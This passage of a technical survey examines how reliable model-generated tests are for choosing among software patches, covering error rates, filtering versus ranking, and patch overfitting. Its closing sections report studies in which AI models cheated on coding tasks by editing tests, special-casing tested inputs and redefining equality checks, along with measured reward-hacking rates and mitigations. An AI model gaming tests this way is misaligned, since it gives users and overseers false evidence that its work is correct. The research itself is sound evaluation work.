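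| Model | Reference recognition | Wrong rejection | Correct acceptance | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.29 | 88.57 | 50.20 | 9.21 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11 | 83.74 | 62.19 | 7.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17 | 85.91 | 66.76 | 7.11 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.12 | 80.24 | 40.64 | 5.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 74.12 | 76.47 | 5.49 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 49.60 | 84.69 | 61.68 | 5.17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.03 | 82.53 | 49.36 | 4.52 |
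| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.89 | 80.53 | 44.62 | 3.88 |
| GLM-5.3 | 38.77 | 85.36 | 53.55 | 3.72 |

Nearly all of these models wrote tests that were better at rejecting wrong patches than at accepting correct ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected almost nine out of ten wrong patches but accepted only half of the correct ones. They accepted the reference patch more often, on at least 59 percent of tasks, so the older check, which uses that patch, overstates how often these tests accept correct patches.

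Claude Opus 4.8 was more balanced, so a pass or a fail on its tests means something different. With GPT-5.6 Sol, at most 11.4 percent of wrong patches passed (100 − 88.57), compared with 50.2 percent of correct ones, so a correct patch was at least 4.4 times as likely to pass. With Opus 4.8, it was about 3 times as likely. On the other hand, a wrong patch was about 3 times as likely as a correct one to fail Opus 4.8's tests, but only about 1.8 times as likely to fail GPT-5.6 Sol's. Passing is stronger evidence with GPT-5.6 Sol's tests, and failing is stronger evidence with those of Opus 4.8. (These ratios use averages over all tasks, and they could be very different for a single bug.)

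A test with an impossible expected result rejects every patch, so rejecting most wrong patches isn't by itself a good sign. On the DeepSWE tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 96.82 percent of wrong patches but accepted only 34.26 percent of correct ones, with a joint rate of 2.73 percent. On the Multilingual tasks, they rejected 82.57 percent of wrong patches and accepted 79.19 percent of correct ones, with a joint rate of 16.17 percent. The two sets differ in both their tasks and the patches available, so the comparison doesn't show why DeepSWE was harder.

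GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected every wrong patch on 47.66 percent of tasks and accepted every correct patch on 28.59 percent, but they did both on only 9.21 percent. If the two outcomes were independent, they would coincide on about 13.6 percent of tasks. Tests strict enough to reject every wrong patch seem more likely than others to reject a correct one, which would help explain the low joint rates.

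The order of the leading models is uncertain because GPT-5.6 Sol's leads over Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 are not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's joint rate is 6.95 to 11.47 percent. This interval accounts for variation in which tasks were sampled, but not for the chance that the same model would write different tests in another run.

The models also often succeeded on different tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol met all three conditions on 57 tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 on 49, with 25 tasks in common. At least one model succeeded on 81 tasks, or 13 percent of the benchmark, but a system using both would still need a way to tell which model's tests to trust on a new bug.

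### One test that is both too lax and too strict

The web server Caddy has a setting, `default_bind`, that lists the network addresses its sites use by default. In one of the Multilingual tasks, Caddy fails to start if the setting contains more than one address, because reading the second causes an error. A correct patch has to accept several addresses and still let an individual site override them.

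GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a fail-to-pass test for this bug, but it differs from the official tests on two points that the issue does not specify.

| | Official tests | Generated test |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the addresses | Must match | Doesn't matter |
| Empty `default_bind` | Not checked | Must cause an error |

The generated test ignores the order of the addresses, so it accepts patch 65 in the pool, which the official tests reject. It also requires an error when the setting is empty, so it rejects patch 13, which passes the official tests. Over the whole pools, the test rejects 66.2 percent of the incorrect patches and accepts 49.1 percent of the correct ones.

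The rejection is the clearer mistake, since the test adds a requirement found in neither the issue nor the official tests. The acceptance counts as a mistake only because the official tests require a certain order. If the order doesn't matter to someone running Caddy, the generated test correctly leaves it unchecked, and the official tests are too strict. The researchers' check of the official tests did not remove this task, so some of the "incorrect" patches elsewhere in the benchmark may also be acceptable fixes.

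### Why the joint rate understates how useful the tests are

SWEPatchTest excluded tasks on which test-writing systems consistently succeeded, so its rates apply to harder bugs than usual. Some of those systems used models from the same families as the models in the final comparison. On an ordinary mix of bugs, reference recognition would probably be higher, and the other rates might be too.

The joint rate is also a strict standard, because a task has about 133 patches on average and a single wrong verdict makes the whole task a failure. If a set of tests classified each patch correctly 98 percent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would classify all 133 correctly only about 7 percent of the time. Real errors aren't independent, because many patches share the same fault, but the example shows that fairly accurate tests can still have a joint rate below 10 percent. Adding more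 patches to the pools would also lower the rate, even if the tests stayed the same.

Choosing one correct patch is easier than judging every patch correctly. Tests that reject half of the correct patches may still accept one, which is enough if they also reject the wrong patches. SWEPatchTest also counts a patch as rejected if it fails any test in the set, so one wrong test among ten can reject every correct patch. With CodeMonkeys' test voting, the other nine tests could still rank a correct patch first.

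## When do test errors change which patch is chosen?

A wrong verdict on one patch does harm only if it changes which patch the system submits. That depends on the other candidates and on how the system uses the test results. The simplest method is a filter, which discards every patch that fails the tests and submits one of the rest at random.

Let *p* be the share of candidates that are correct, *a* the share of correct patches that pass the tests, and *f* the share of incorrect patches that pass. Of all candidates, a fraction *pa* is correct and passes, and a fraction (1 − *p*)*f* is incorrect and passes. Among the patches that pass, the share that is correct is therefore

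$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)f}$$

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests in *SWEPatchTest* accepted about 50 percent of correct patches and at most 11.4 percent of incorrect ones. The table shows the results of applying these rates to two pools of 100 patches.

| Pool | Correct patches that pass | Incorrect patches that pass | Share of passing patches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 correct, 50 incorrect | 25 | 5.7 | 81% |
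| 10 correct, 90 incorrect | 5 | 10.3 | 33% |

The tests are equally good in both rows. In the second row, wrong patches still outnumber correct ones two to one after filtering, because there were nine times as many at the start. The same tests can therefore work well for a bug the model usually fixes and poorly for one it rarely fixes.

These numbers are only an illustration, because both rates are averages over many bugs. The 11.4 percent is also an upper limit, since it includes runs that ended without a clear result.

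The same formula is simpler in terms of odds. Passing the tests multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by *a*/*f*, which is about 4.4 here. In the second pool, odds of 1 to 9 become 4.4 to 9. Stricter tests help only if they raise *a*/*f*. If they halve both *a* and *f*, the passing patches are no more likely to be correct, and half as many patches pass.

### Drawing more candidates

A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct patch, but also more likely to contain a wrong patch that passes the tests. If each wrong patch passes independently with probability *f*, the chance that at least one of ten wrong patches passes is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>10</sup>, or about 70 percent at the rate above.

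Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, worked out how these two effects combine. Let *s* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*f* be the chance that a randomly drawn candidate passes. If a system draws *N* candidates and submits nothing when none of them passes, the chance that it submits a correct patch is

$$\frac{pa}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

The first factor is the share of passing patches that are correct, as before. The second is the chance that at least one patch passes. Drawing more candidates brings the second factor close to 1 but doesn't affect the first, so the success rate levels off at *pa*/*s*. The next table shows this for a bug that the model fixes 10 percent of the time.

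| Candidates drawn | Chance that at least one is correct | Chance that the filter submits a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 27% | 13% |
| 10 | 65% | 27% |
| 50 | 99% | 33% |

With 50 candidates, the pool almost certainly contains a correct patch, but the system submits a correct one only a third of the time, and drawing more candidates would not help.

In the first row, the filter halves the success rate because it discards half of the correct patches and there are no others to choose from. Iyengar measured the same effect on SWE-bench Verified, filtering with a language model's estimate of whether a patch is correct rather than with generated tests. With one patch per issue, submitting only patches rated above 0.5 lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5 to 25.1 percent. The best policy was to use no filter with one patch, a lenient filter with two, and a stricter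 one with four or more.

The formula also implies that this kind of filter can stop at the first patch that passes, since later passing patches are no more likely to be correct. On programming-contest problems with existing tests, Iyengar found that stopping early used 5 to 25 percent less computation and had about the same success rate.

### Why real errors cluster

The calculations so far treat each patch's result as independent, but real patches often share faults. In SWEPatchTest, false acceptances cluster strongly. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests accepted 11.4 percent of wrong patches. If these errors were independent, the tests would reject all 89 wrong patches of an average task about once in 50,000 tasks. They actually rejected every wrong patch on 48 percent of tasks.

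The false acceptances must therefore come from the other 52 percent of tasks, where up to 22 percent of wrong patches passed on average. If errors were independent within each of those tasks, the chance that at least one of ten wrong patches passes would be about 91 percent in those tasks and zero in the rest, or 48 percent overall. That is lower than the 70 percent above, but the risk is concentrated in about half of the bugs, and nobody knows in advance whether a new bug is one of them.

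The share of correct candidates also varies widely. Iyengar looked at 175 systems that had submitted results for SWE-bench Verified and found that 67 of the 500 issues were each solved by fewer than 5 percent of the systems, including 26 that none solved. If all the candidates for a bug are wrong, any patch that passes is a false acceptance, however good the tests are.

Tests can also share mistakes, and the more they share, the less a second set of tests helps. Suppose a system requires each patch to pass two sets of tests, each with the rates above. If their mistakes are independent, 25 percent of correct patches and 1.3 percent of incorrect ones pass both. In the pool with 10 percent correct patches, the share of passing patches that are correct then rises from 33 to 68 percent, but the tests reject three quarters of the correct patches. If the second set makes exactly the same mistakes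 as the first, it rejects no additional patches and the share stays at 33 percent.

Iyengar found examples of both with model judges, which read an answer and decide whether it is right. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, one call to a randomly chosen judge accepted 50.7 percent of wrong answers and 93.1 percent of correct ones. A majority vote over nine calls accepted 53.4 and 95.5 percent, a proportionally larger increase for wrong answers. The judges tended to make the same mistakes, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct ones by 7 percent. Generated tests differ from judges, but in both cases additional checks must raise the ratio *a*/*f* to improve selection.

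### The limits of resampling

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examines whether a weak model that writes programs until one passes the tests can match a strong model that gets one attempt.

The filter was the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP, and the much larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ were used to check whether a passing program was correct. One task is to return the positive numbers in a list. A program generated by CodeGen also converted each number to an integer. It passed the original tests because they contained only integers, but it failed the larger set.

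With a filter like this, extra attempts eventually produce a program that passes, but they don't make that program more likely to be correct. A weak model therefore can't catch up with a strong one, whatever its budget, if

$$P_{\text{strong}}(\text{correct}) > P_{\text{weak}}(\text{correct} \mid \text{passes the tests})$$

For example, if 80 percent of a weak model's passing programs are correct and a strong model is right 85 percent of the time on its first attempt, no number of attempts will bring the weak model up to the strong model's accuracy. In the experiments, many of the weaker models could not match GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy with any number of attempts. A larger share of their passing programs was wrong, mainly on tasks with poor tests.

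Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does damage. They drew 200 programs per HumanEval task and shuffled them 1,000 times. A correct submission earned 1 point, a wrong one lost a fixed number of points, and submitting nothing scored 0. When a wrong submission lost 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they tested from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When the penalty was large enough, it was best to make no attempts.

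The best number is low because tasks differ in difficulty. A language model solves the easy ones within a few attempts, so a task that still has no passing program is probably hard. On hard tasks, a larger share of passing programs is wrong. The paper includes a simple probability model of this, with rates estimated from Llama 3.1 8B. It assumes that 58 percent of tasks are easy, and that a program is correct 87 percent of the time on easy tasks and 13 percent of the time on the rest. Correct programs always pass, and wrong ones pass 25 percent of the time. The table is calculated from these rates, and each row assumes all earlier attempts failed the tests.

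| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | A correct program passes | A wrong program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% |

From the third attempt on, a wrong program is more likely to pass than a correct one. If a wrong submission does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts.

Many more attempts were worthwhile for the Code Llama and Command models, especially when the penalty for a wrong submission was small, because the share of wrong programs among those that passed rose much more slowly with further attempts. The researchers could not explain the difference. If wrong submissions carry no penalty, extra attempts never reduce the expected number of correct submissions, although they may add very little.

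These experiments used human-written tests, short programs and models that are now old, and the tests never rejected a correct program. Stroebl and colleagues did not settle how the results would change with generated tests, and the question still appears to be open. Iyengar's follow-up confirms that imperfect checks limit success, but it uses existing tests, model judges and reward models.

Generated tests would probably make the limit worse in one respect. Stroebl and colleagues considered false rejections a smaller problem than false acceptances, because a system can keep sampling until a correct program passes. They noted that more sampling doesn't help if the tests reject every correct program, but did not know whether that happens in practice. Generated tests can easily cause it. The test for `initials` that expected "A.L." instead of "AL" rejects every correct patch, so *a* is zero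 and any patch that passes is wrong. More attempts then only raise the chance of submitting a wrong patch.

Tests that reject every correct patch may be common. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in the automatic checks used to train models, cites a study in which 61.9 percent of model-written repair tests were defective and rejected the reference patch. The share that rejects every correct patch may be lower, because a test can reject the reference patch and still accept another correct one.

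How well a fixed set of tests works also depends on which model writes the programs. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 1.5 percent of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31 percent of those from GPT-4o. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the tests catch a smaller share of them. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' finding because *p* rises too. Suppose the weak model is right 10 percent of the time and the strong one 90 percent, and every correct program passes. At the acceptance rates above, about 88 percent of the weak model's passing programs would be correct, compared with 97 percent of the strong model's.

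*Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) tested programs that two small models, Qwen 2.5 Coder 1.5B and 3B, wrote for contest problems. Wrong programs tended to fail many of the tests, so any one test was about as good at rejecting them as any other. The choice of test probably matters more with stronger models, whose wrong programs pass more of the tests.

### Filtering and ranking

The limits above apply to a filter. Many systems instead rank patches by the number of tests they pass, so a failed test lowers a patch's score by one point instead of eliminating the patch.

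The table compares a correct patch with a wrong one on a single test.

| Correct patch | Wrong patch | Effect on the filter | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Discards the wrong patch | Correct patch gains a point on the wrong one |
| Passes | Passes | None | None |
| Fails | Fails | Discards both | None |
| Fails | Passes | Discards the correct patch | Wrong patch gains a point on the correct one |

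Only discriminating tests, which some patches pass and others fail, can change how patches rank by number of tests passed. A test that every patch passes has no effect on filtering either, but one that every patch fails can leave a filter with no patch to submit, unless the system then ignores the test, as Agentless does.

The correct patch ranks above the wrong one if more tests favour it (the first row) than favour the wrong patch (the last row). A ranking can therefore be right even if most of the tests are wrong, as in the B4 simulation. But nine accurate tests that both patches pass can't offset one toxic test, which only the wrong patch passes.

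A false acceptance alone therefore doesn't make a wrong patch win a ranking. If a correct patch passes the same test, the two are tied on that test, and other tests can still separate them. If none do, the tie-break rule decides. For example, CodeMonkeys picks the shorter patch, and Agentless submits the one whose text appears most often. Neither rule checks what the patch does, so a system with weak tests may be choosing by length or frequency. This may happen often, since more than a third of the repository tasks in Cai's data had no discriminating test.

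A filter that requires patches to pass every test becomes stricter as the number of tests grows. If each of ten tests accepts a correct patch 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the patch passes all ten only 35 percent of the time. Ranking patches by how many tests they pass avoids this problem if wrong patches fail more of the tests.

Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, found a similar problem when they used model-written tests to filter training data. They kept only programs that passed every test, varied the number of tests from one to four, and trained a model on 70,000 of the surviving programs each time. Requiring two tests instead of one improved the trained model's score by about 3 points, but requiring three or four lowered it again. The stricter filters had removed a disproportionate share of the hard problems.

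They also tried accepting programs that passed only 70 percent of the tests. This helped when the tests covered edge cases and likely mistakes, but hurt when the tests were simple, because too many wrong programs passed. These results are about how useful the programs were as training data, so the best number of tests for choosing a patch may differ.

### A shared misreading

Test errors do the most damage when the patches contain the same errors. For example, the model may sometimes misread the bug report for `initials` and conclude that the function should return an empty string for a badly typed name.

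The model writes ten patches and ten tests. Four patches are correct, five return an empty text, and one returns a question mark. Three tests expect the initials of badly typed names, four expect an empty text, and three use ordinary names such as "Alan Turing", which every patch handles correctly.

| Patches | Tests that expect initials (3) | Tests that expect an empty text (4) | Tests with ordinary names (3) | Tests passed |
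|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 correct | pass | fail | pass | 6 |
| 5 that return an empty text | fail | pass | pass | 7 |
| 1 that returns a question mark | fail | fail | pass | 3 |

Counting passed tests selects a wrong patch, which passes 7 of the ten tests, over a correct one, which passes 6. CodeT multiplies group size by tests passed and also selects a wrong patch, by a larger margin of 35 (5 × 7) to 24 (4 × 6), because the misreading is also more common among the patches. A filter that requires all ten tests to pass rejects every patch.

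Running the tests on the original code doesn't reveal the problem, because the original function crashes on every badly typed name, whatever result the test expects.

Now suppose the system finds and removes two of the four misread tests. The results depend on the rule.

| Rule | Correct patches | Patches that return an empty text |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 6 | 5 |
| Group size × tests passed | 24 | 25 |
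| Square root of group size × tests passed | 12.0 | 11.2 |

Counting now selects a correct patch, but the plain product still selects a wrong one. With CodeT's square root, the product also selects a correct patch. Removing only one misread test would have left the count tied at 6 to 6. A tie-breaking rule that prefers shorter patches could easily choose a wrong one, because catching an error and returning an empty text takes very little code.

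The three tests with ordinary names can also affect the result, even though every patch passes them. If patches are ranked by the number of tests they pass, each of these tests adds one point to both groups, so the order doesn't change. CodeT multiplies that number by the size of the group, so each test adds 4 to the score of the correct patches and 5 to the score of the others. Without these three tests, the correct patches would lead 12 to 10. Easy tests can therefore favour the larger group when a rule multiplies by group size. However, removing them would also remove the check for patches that break ordinary names.

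Drawing more patches wouldn't correct the misreading. Iyengar shows that when a system submits the highest-scoring candidate, its success rate approaches the share of correct patches among those with the highest possible score as the pool grows. With the original ten tests, a correct patch scores 6 and a patch based on the misreading scores 7, so a larger pool makes the system more likely to submit a misread patch. Removing two misread tests gives correct patches the highest score, and a larger pool then helps.

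The distribution of errors can therefore matter more than their number. If the four wrong tests had each expected a different arbitrary result, no patch would have passed them, and the correct patches would have won by 6 to 3. Gupta and Joshi reach a similar conclusion about training, where a model learns from the verdicts of an automatic check, unlike when choosing among finished patches. In one study they describe, a model trained with the verdicts reversed on 40 percent of questions still reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 percent without errors. In another, the check wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and the score on a set of arithmetic tasks fell from 85.6 to 0.6 percent as the model learned to exploit the error.

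## How often do patches that pass generated tests overfit or special-case them?

*Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a patch that overfits a generated test. The task, django-12308, is to fix how Django's admin site, where staff view and edit stored records, displays read-only JSON fields. The site showed {'foo': 'bar'} in Python's notation, but valid JSON needs double quotes. A model revised its patch until it passed a generated test that checks the output for one dictionary. The hidden official tests also try other values, and the patch mishandles one of them.

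This is test overfitting. The patch passes the test used to write it but fails held-out tests of the same requirement. A patch to the `initials` function could do the same in three ways:

- It could be an incomplete fix, like Patch A, which replaces pairs of spaces and still crashes on three in a row.
- It could special-case the test by returning "AL" when the name is exactly "Ada Lovelace" with two spaces, and leaving the faulty code in place for every other name.
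- It could alter the test, for example by changing the expected result to whatever the faulty code returns.

Special-casing and altering the test exploit the test itself, but an incomplete fix can be a real attempt at the bug that misses a case. A failed official test doesn't show which of the three happened. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how models learn to cheat during training, likewise counts a solution as "reward hacking" (earning a high score without doing the task) only if the code copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers designed to pass them.

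In a real project, it can be hard to tell an overfitted patch from a legitimate one. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent's patch to Carbon, a PHP date library. The agent added a branch that runs only when certain settings differ from their defaults, because one of the visible tests used such settings. The paper classes this as overfitting to visible tests, but the branch would look ordinary to a reviewer who saw only the code.

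### Wrong patches that passed before language models

Repair tools produced incorrect patches that passed their tests long before language models did. GenProg, one of the best known, deletes lines of a program or copies in lines from elsewhere in it, and keeps a change if the program then passes its tests. Its developers reported fixing 55 of 105 defects. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) found a correct patch for only 2 of the 105. Of two similar tools, RSRepair had correct patches for 2 of 24 defects and AE for 3 of 105.

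Some of the tests checked only that the program ended without reporting an error, so for 37 of GenProg's 55 defects, none of the patches gave the right output on the test inputs. Other patches gave the right outputs but were still wrong. Of 110 such GenProg patches, 104 had the same effect as deleting part of the program or making it stop early. Some of the deletions removed useful features or opened security holes.

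Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found patches that gave the right outputs for 27 defects, compared with GenProg's 18, and correct patches for 3. When they reran GenProg with stronger tests that rejected its wrong patches, it found no patches to replace them.

Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured overfitting with two independent sets of tests. They collected 998 faulty programs that students had written for six exercises in a beginners' course. The instructor had written one set of tests from the exercise descriptions. The researchers generated the other from a correct solution with KLEE, a tool that looks for inputs that run every branch of a program. They used GenProg to build patches with the instructor's tests, then ran the patches on the KLEE tests. The median patch passed all the tests used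 to build it but only 75 percent of the KLEE tests. Patches built with fewer of the instructor's tests did worse.

Overfitting was more severe when the researchers swapped the two sets. Patches built with the generated tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches built with the instructor's tests did on the generated ones. Wrong expected results can't easily explain this, because KLEE generated the tests from a correct solution. A more likely reason is that inputs chosen to run every branch of one solution cover the requirements less well than inputs an instructor chooses from the description. Students also overfitted when they fixed their own programs, and the tools did no worse than the students.

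Researchers next tried to catch such patches by generating more tests. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) evaluated this approach on 224 Java bugs and found that the extra tests could change the patch a tool produced but were not effective at turning a wrong patch into a correct one. DiffTGen, also from 2017, searched for inputs on which the original and patched programs behave differently. It still needed a person or a correct program to decide which behaviour was right, so the oracle problem remained.

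xTestCluster leaves that decision to a developer and tries to reduce the work. Martinez, Kechagia and colleagues (2022), in *Test-based Patch Clustering for Automatically-Generated Patches Assessment*, start with several patches for one bug, all of which pass the project's own tests. Two older test generators write tests for each patched version of the program, and xTestCluster runs every test on every patch. It puts patches that fail the same tests with the same messages into one group, then shows the developer one patch from each group.

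The researchers collected 1,910 patches from 25 Java repair tools, and 1,231 were wrong even though they passed the existing tests. Grouping the patches by how they behaved on generated tests cut the number to review by a median of 50 percent. But the tests separated the patches into more than one group for only about half of the bugs that had at least two different patches. For the other half, the patches either behaved the same or differed in ways that no generated test exposed.

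### How often a passing patch is wrong

GenProg and its successors started from a test that already exposed the bug. SWE-bench provides no such test, so current systems write their own. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, consider starting without a test closer to what developers face when someone reports a bug.

Ahmed and colleagues measured overfitting on the 449 tasks of TDD-Bench Verified. For each task, they took one patch from Agentless and one reproduction test from e-Otter++, a system that writes tests from issues. They counted a patch as passing if the test failed on the original code and passed on the patched code. They then ran the official tests on the passing patches and also tried revising the patches that had not passed. The table shows the results with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

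| | Patches that pass the generated test | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | 179 | 50 | 21.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after revision | 251 | 187 | 64 | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 118 | 58 | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o, after revision | 198 | 127 | 71 | 35.9% |

The paper calls the last column the overfitting rate, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many patches would have been wrong if nobody had run the test. The paper reports that 229 of Claude's 449 original patches were correct, which happens to equal the number that passed the generated test. These totals are enough to calculate the remaining figures.

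| | Correct patches | Wrong patches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the generated test | 179 | 50 | 229 |
| Do not pass it | 50 | 170 | 220 |
| Total | 229 | 220 | 449 |

Overall, 51 percent of the patches are correct, compared with 78 percent of those that pass the test. The test is therefore useful, even though more than a fifth of the passing patches are wrong. Because 78 percent of correct patches and 23 percent of wrong ones pass, a pass multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by about 3.4. However, a system that submitted only passing patches would discard 50 correct ones, or 22 percent of all the correct patches.

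The study has one patch and one test per task, so it measures how well a test filters patches, not how well it chooses among several. It also doesn't show why the 50 wrong patches passed. The generated test may have been correct but too narrow, as in the Django example, or based on the same misreading as the patch. Some of the patches may be acceptable fixes that an overly strict official test rejected. It is just as hard to explain in detail why correct patches failed the generated tests. With Claude, 63 percent of e-Otter++'s tests failed before the reference patch and passed after it, so more than a third of the tests were themselves faulty.

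A more recent study, *Done, But Still Working* (2026), found similar error rates when agents check their own work as they go. It examined 893 runs of coding agents using Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, at the moment when the agent's own testing first succeeded. In about half of the runs, the agent had run the test file or module that also holds the hidden tests, and 72 percent of those patches were correct. The figure was 60 percent when the agent ran other tests from the project, and also 60 percent when it ran only a script it had written itself, though that last group included only about 45 runs (5 percent).

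With mini-SWE-agent, a simple coding agent, 25 to 34 percent of the runs that passed such a self-test had a wrong patch when they passed. Only 2 to 6 percent later produced a correct one, so letting the agent keep working after a false acceptance would have saved few of these runs.

### Revising a patch until it passes

For the 220 tasks on which the Claude patch had not passed, Ahmed and colleagues used a loop that could change either the patch or the test:

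1. The system runs the test on the original and the patched code and collects the output.
2. A model reads the output, the test and the functions that the patch changed, and decides whether to revise the patch or the test.
3. The model makes the revision with some extra hints, such as the line that probably contains the fault and the most relevant line of the issue.
4. If the test is still not fail-to-pass, the system scores the new pair and keeps it only if it scores higher than the old one.

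The loop runs for at most 15 rounds. The score for a test *t*, the original code *c*<sub>old</sub> and the patched code *c*<sub>new</sub> is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\,\text{isFail}(t, c_{\text{old}}) + \tfrac{1}{3}\,\text{isPass}(t, c_{\text{new}}) + \tfrac{1}{3}\,\text{coverage}(c_{\text{old}}, c_{\text{new}}, t)$$

The first two terms are each 0 or 1. The third is line coverage, defined here as the share of the patch's deleted or added lines that the test runs. Nothing in the score depends on the issue, so a patch and a test that are wrong in the same way can get the maximum score.

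The loop produced 22 new passing pairs with Claude, and 14 of those patches were wrong (15 according to another table in the paper). About a third of the patches that passed after revision were correct, compared with 78 percent of those that passed at the first attempt. Part of the difference must come from the tasks, since a patch that doesn't pass at first is more likely to involve a hard bug or a faulty test. Even so, 23 percent of the 220 patches were already correct before any revision, so a pass after revision was only slightly better evidence of correctness than no pass.

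The net benefit was even smaller, with the loop solving four more tasks out of 449. One of the correct revised patches had been correct before revision, and revision made two other correct patches wrong.

In 18 of the 22 cases, the model changed only the patch, and in three it changed only the test. The researchers take this as a sign that the model treats tests as mostly right. This is risky when more than a third of the tests are faulty, because the model may change a correct patch to make it pass a faulty test.

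One issue in astropy, a library for astronomers, was that quotation marks in stored text sometimes changed from double to single. After revision, a patch for this issue called the text-replacement function three times to get the result that the generated test expected. The researchers regard this as fitting the code to the test. In other tasks, the model made a test pass by using reflection, which lets code reach parts of a program that are meant to be private. The researchers warn that this could create a security risk.

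The researchers then tried hiding the test from the model during revision, so that it couldn't write code aimed at particular inputs.

| Shown to the model | Claude: newly passing | Claude: wrong | GPT-4o: newly passing | GPT-4o: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test and hints | 22 | 15 | 22 | 13 |
| Hints only | 18 | 13 | 17 | 12 |
| Neither | 14 | 8 | 16 | 11 |

 

Hiding the test reduced the number of wrong patches that passed, but also the number of correct ones, from 7 to 5 or 6 with Claude and from 9 to 5 with GPT-4o. The share of wrong patches rose in some rows and fell in others, and each row has only 14 to 22 patches, so the table doesn't show that hiding the test makes a pass more reliable. It does show that a patch can overfit a test the model never sees. The model still learned that its patch had failed, and the loop continued until some version passed.

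In another experiment, the researchers revealed the official reproduction tests and hid only the official regression tests. Of the 223 Claude patches that passed the revealed tests, 13 (5.8 percent) failed a regression test. With GPT-4o, 22 of 194 did (11.3 percent). These rates are low partly because most of the tests that decide correctness were no longer hidden. With Claude, solved tasks rose only from 229 to 243, so faulty generated tests were not the main obstacle. For most of the unsolved tasks, the loop failed to produce a correct patch even with the official test.

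(The table for this experiment lists 210 correct patches, not 243, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The starting figure of 229 is plausible, because Agentless solved 50.8 percent of SWE-bench Verified with the same model, which would be about 228 of 449 tasks.)

Among Claude patches that passed the generated test, the test ran an average of 95 percent of the changed lines in correct patches and 90 percent in wrong ones. Low line coverage is therefore a mild warning sign. But a test can run every changed line with one input and miss the input that fails, so high coverage is little reassurance.

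### When models exploit the tests

None of these figures separate incomplete fixes from special-casing. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) isolated deliberate exploitation by giving models tests that contradict the task description. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to return "false" for 7. A program can pass by adding a line that handles 7 separately. The instructions told the models to follow the description and to stop if a test was wrong, so the researchers counted any pass as cheating.

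ImpossibleBench altered the tests of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench so that code can pass only by violating the task's specification. One expected result is wrong in the "one-off" version, and two checks contradict each other in the "conflicting" version. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off repository tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 percent of the conflicting repository tasks.

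The models edited the tests, special-cased the tested inputs, redefined the "equals" comparison so that it always succeeded, or counted calls so that the same input gave different results. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. On one-off repository tasks, OpenAI's models mostly special-cased inputs.

Zhong and colleagues also tested several ways to reduce cheating:

- Making the tests read-only prevented edits but not special-casing.
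- Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, although the models then solved fewer of the original tasks.
- Stricter instructions lowered GPT-5's rate from 92 to 1 percent on conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, but only from 66 to 54 percent on conflicting repository tasks.
- Letting the model stop and ask for a person lowered GPT-5's rate on those repository tasks from 54 to 9 percent, but helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

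Newer models still exploit tests. *Reward Hacking*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's exploitation rate on impossible coding problems as 37.5 percent, or 20.0 percent with an instruction not to cheat. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 45.0 and 37.5 percent. These figures can't be compared directly with those from ImpossibleBench, which uses different problems.

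Other studies use ordinary tasks, where the evidence is harder to interpret. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents visible tests of single features and withheld tests that combine those features. Every leading agent scored almost perfectly on the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. *SpecBench* uses this gap to measure reward hacking. But by the standard of *Countdown-Code*, the gap alone doesn't prove reward hacking, because an agent can build each feature without gaming the tests and still fail to make the features work together.

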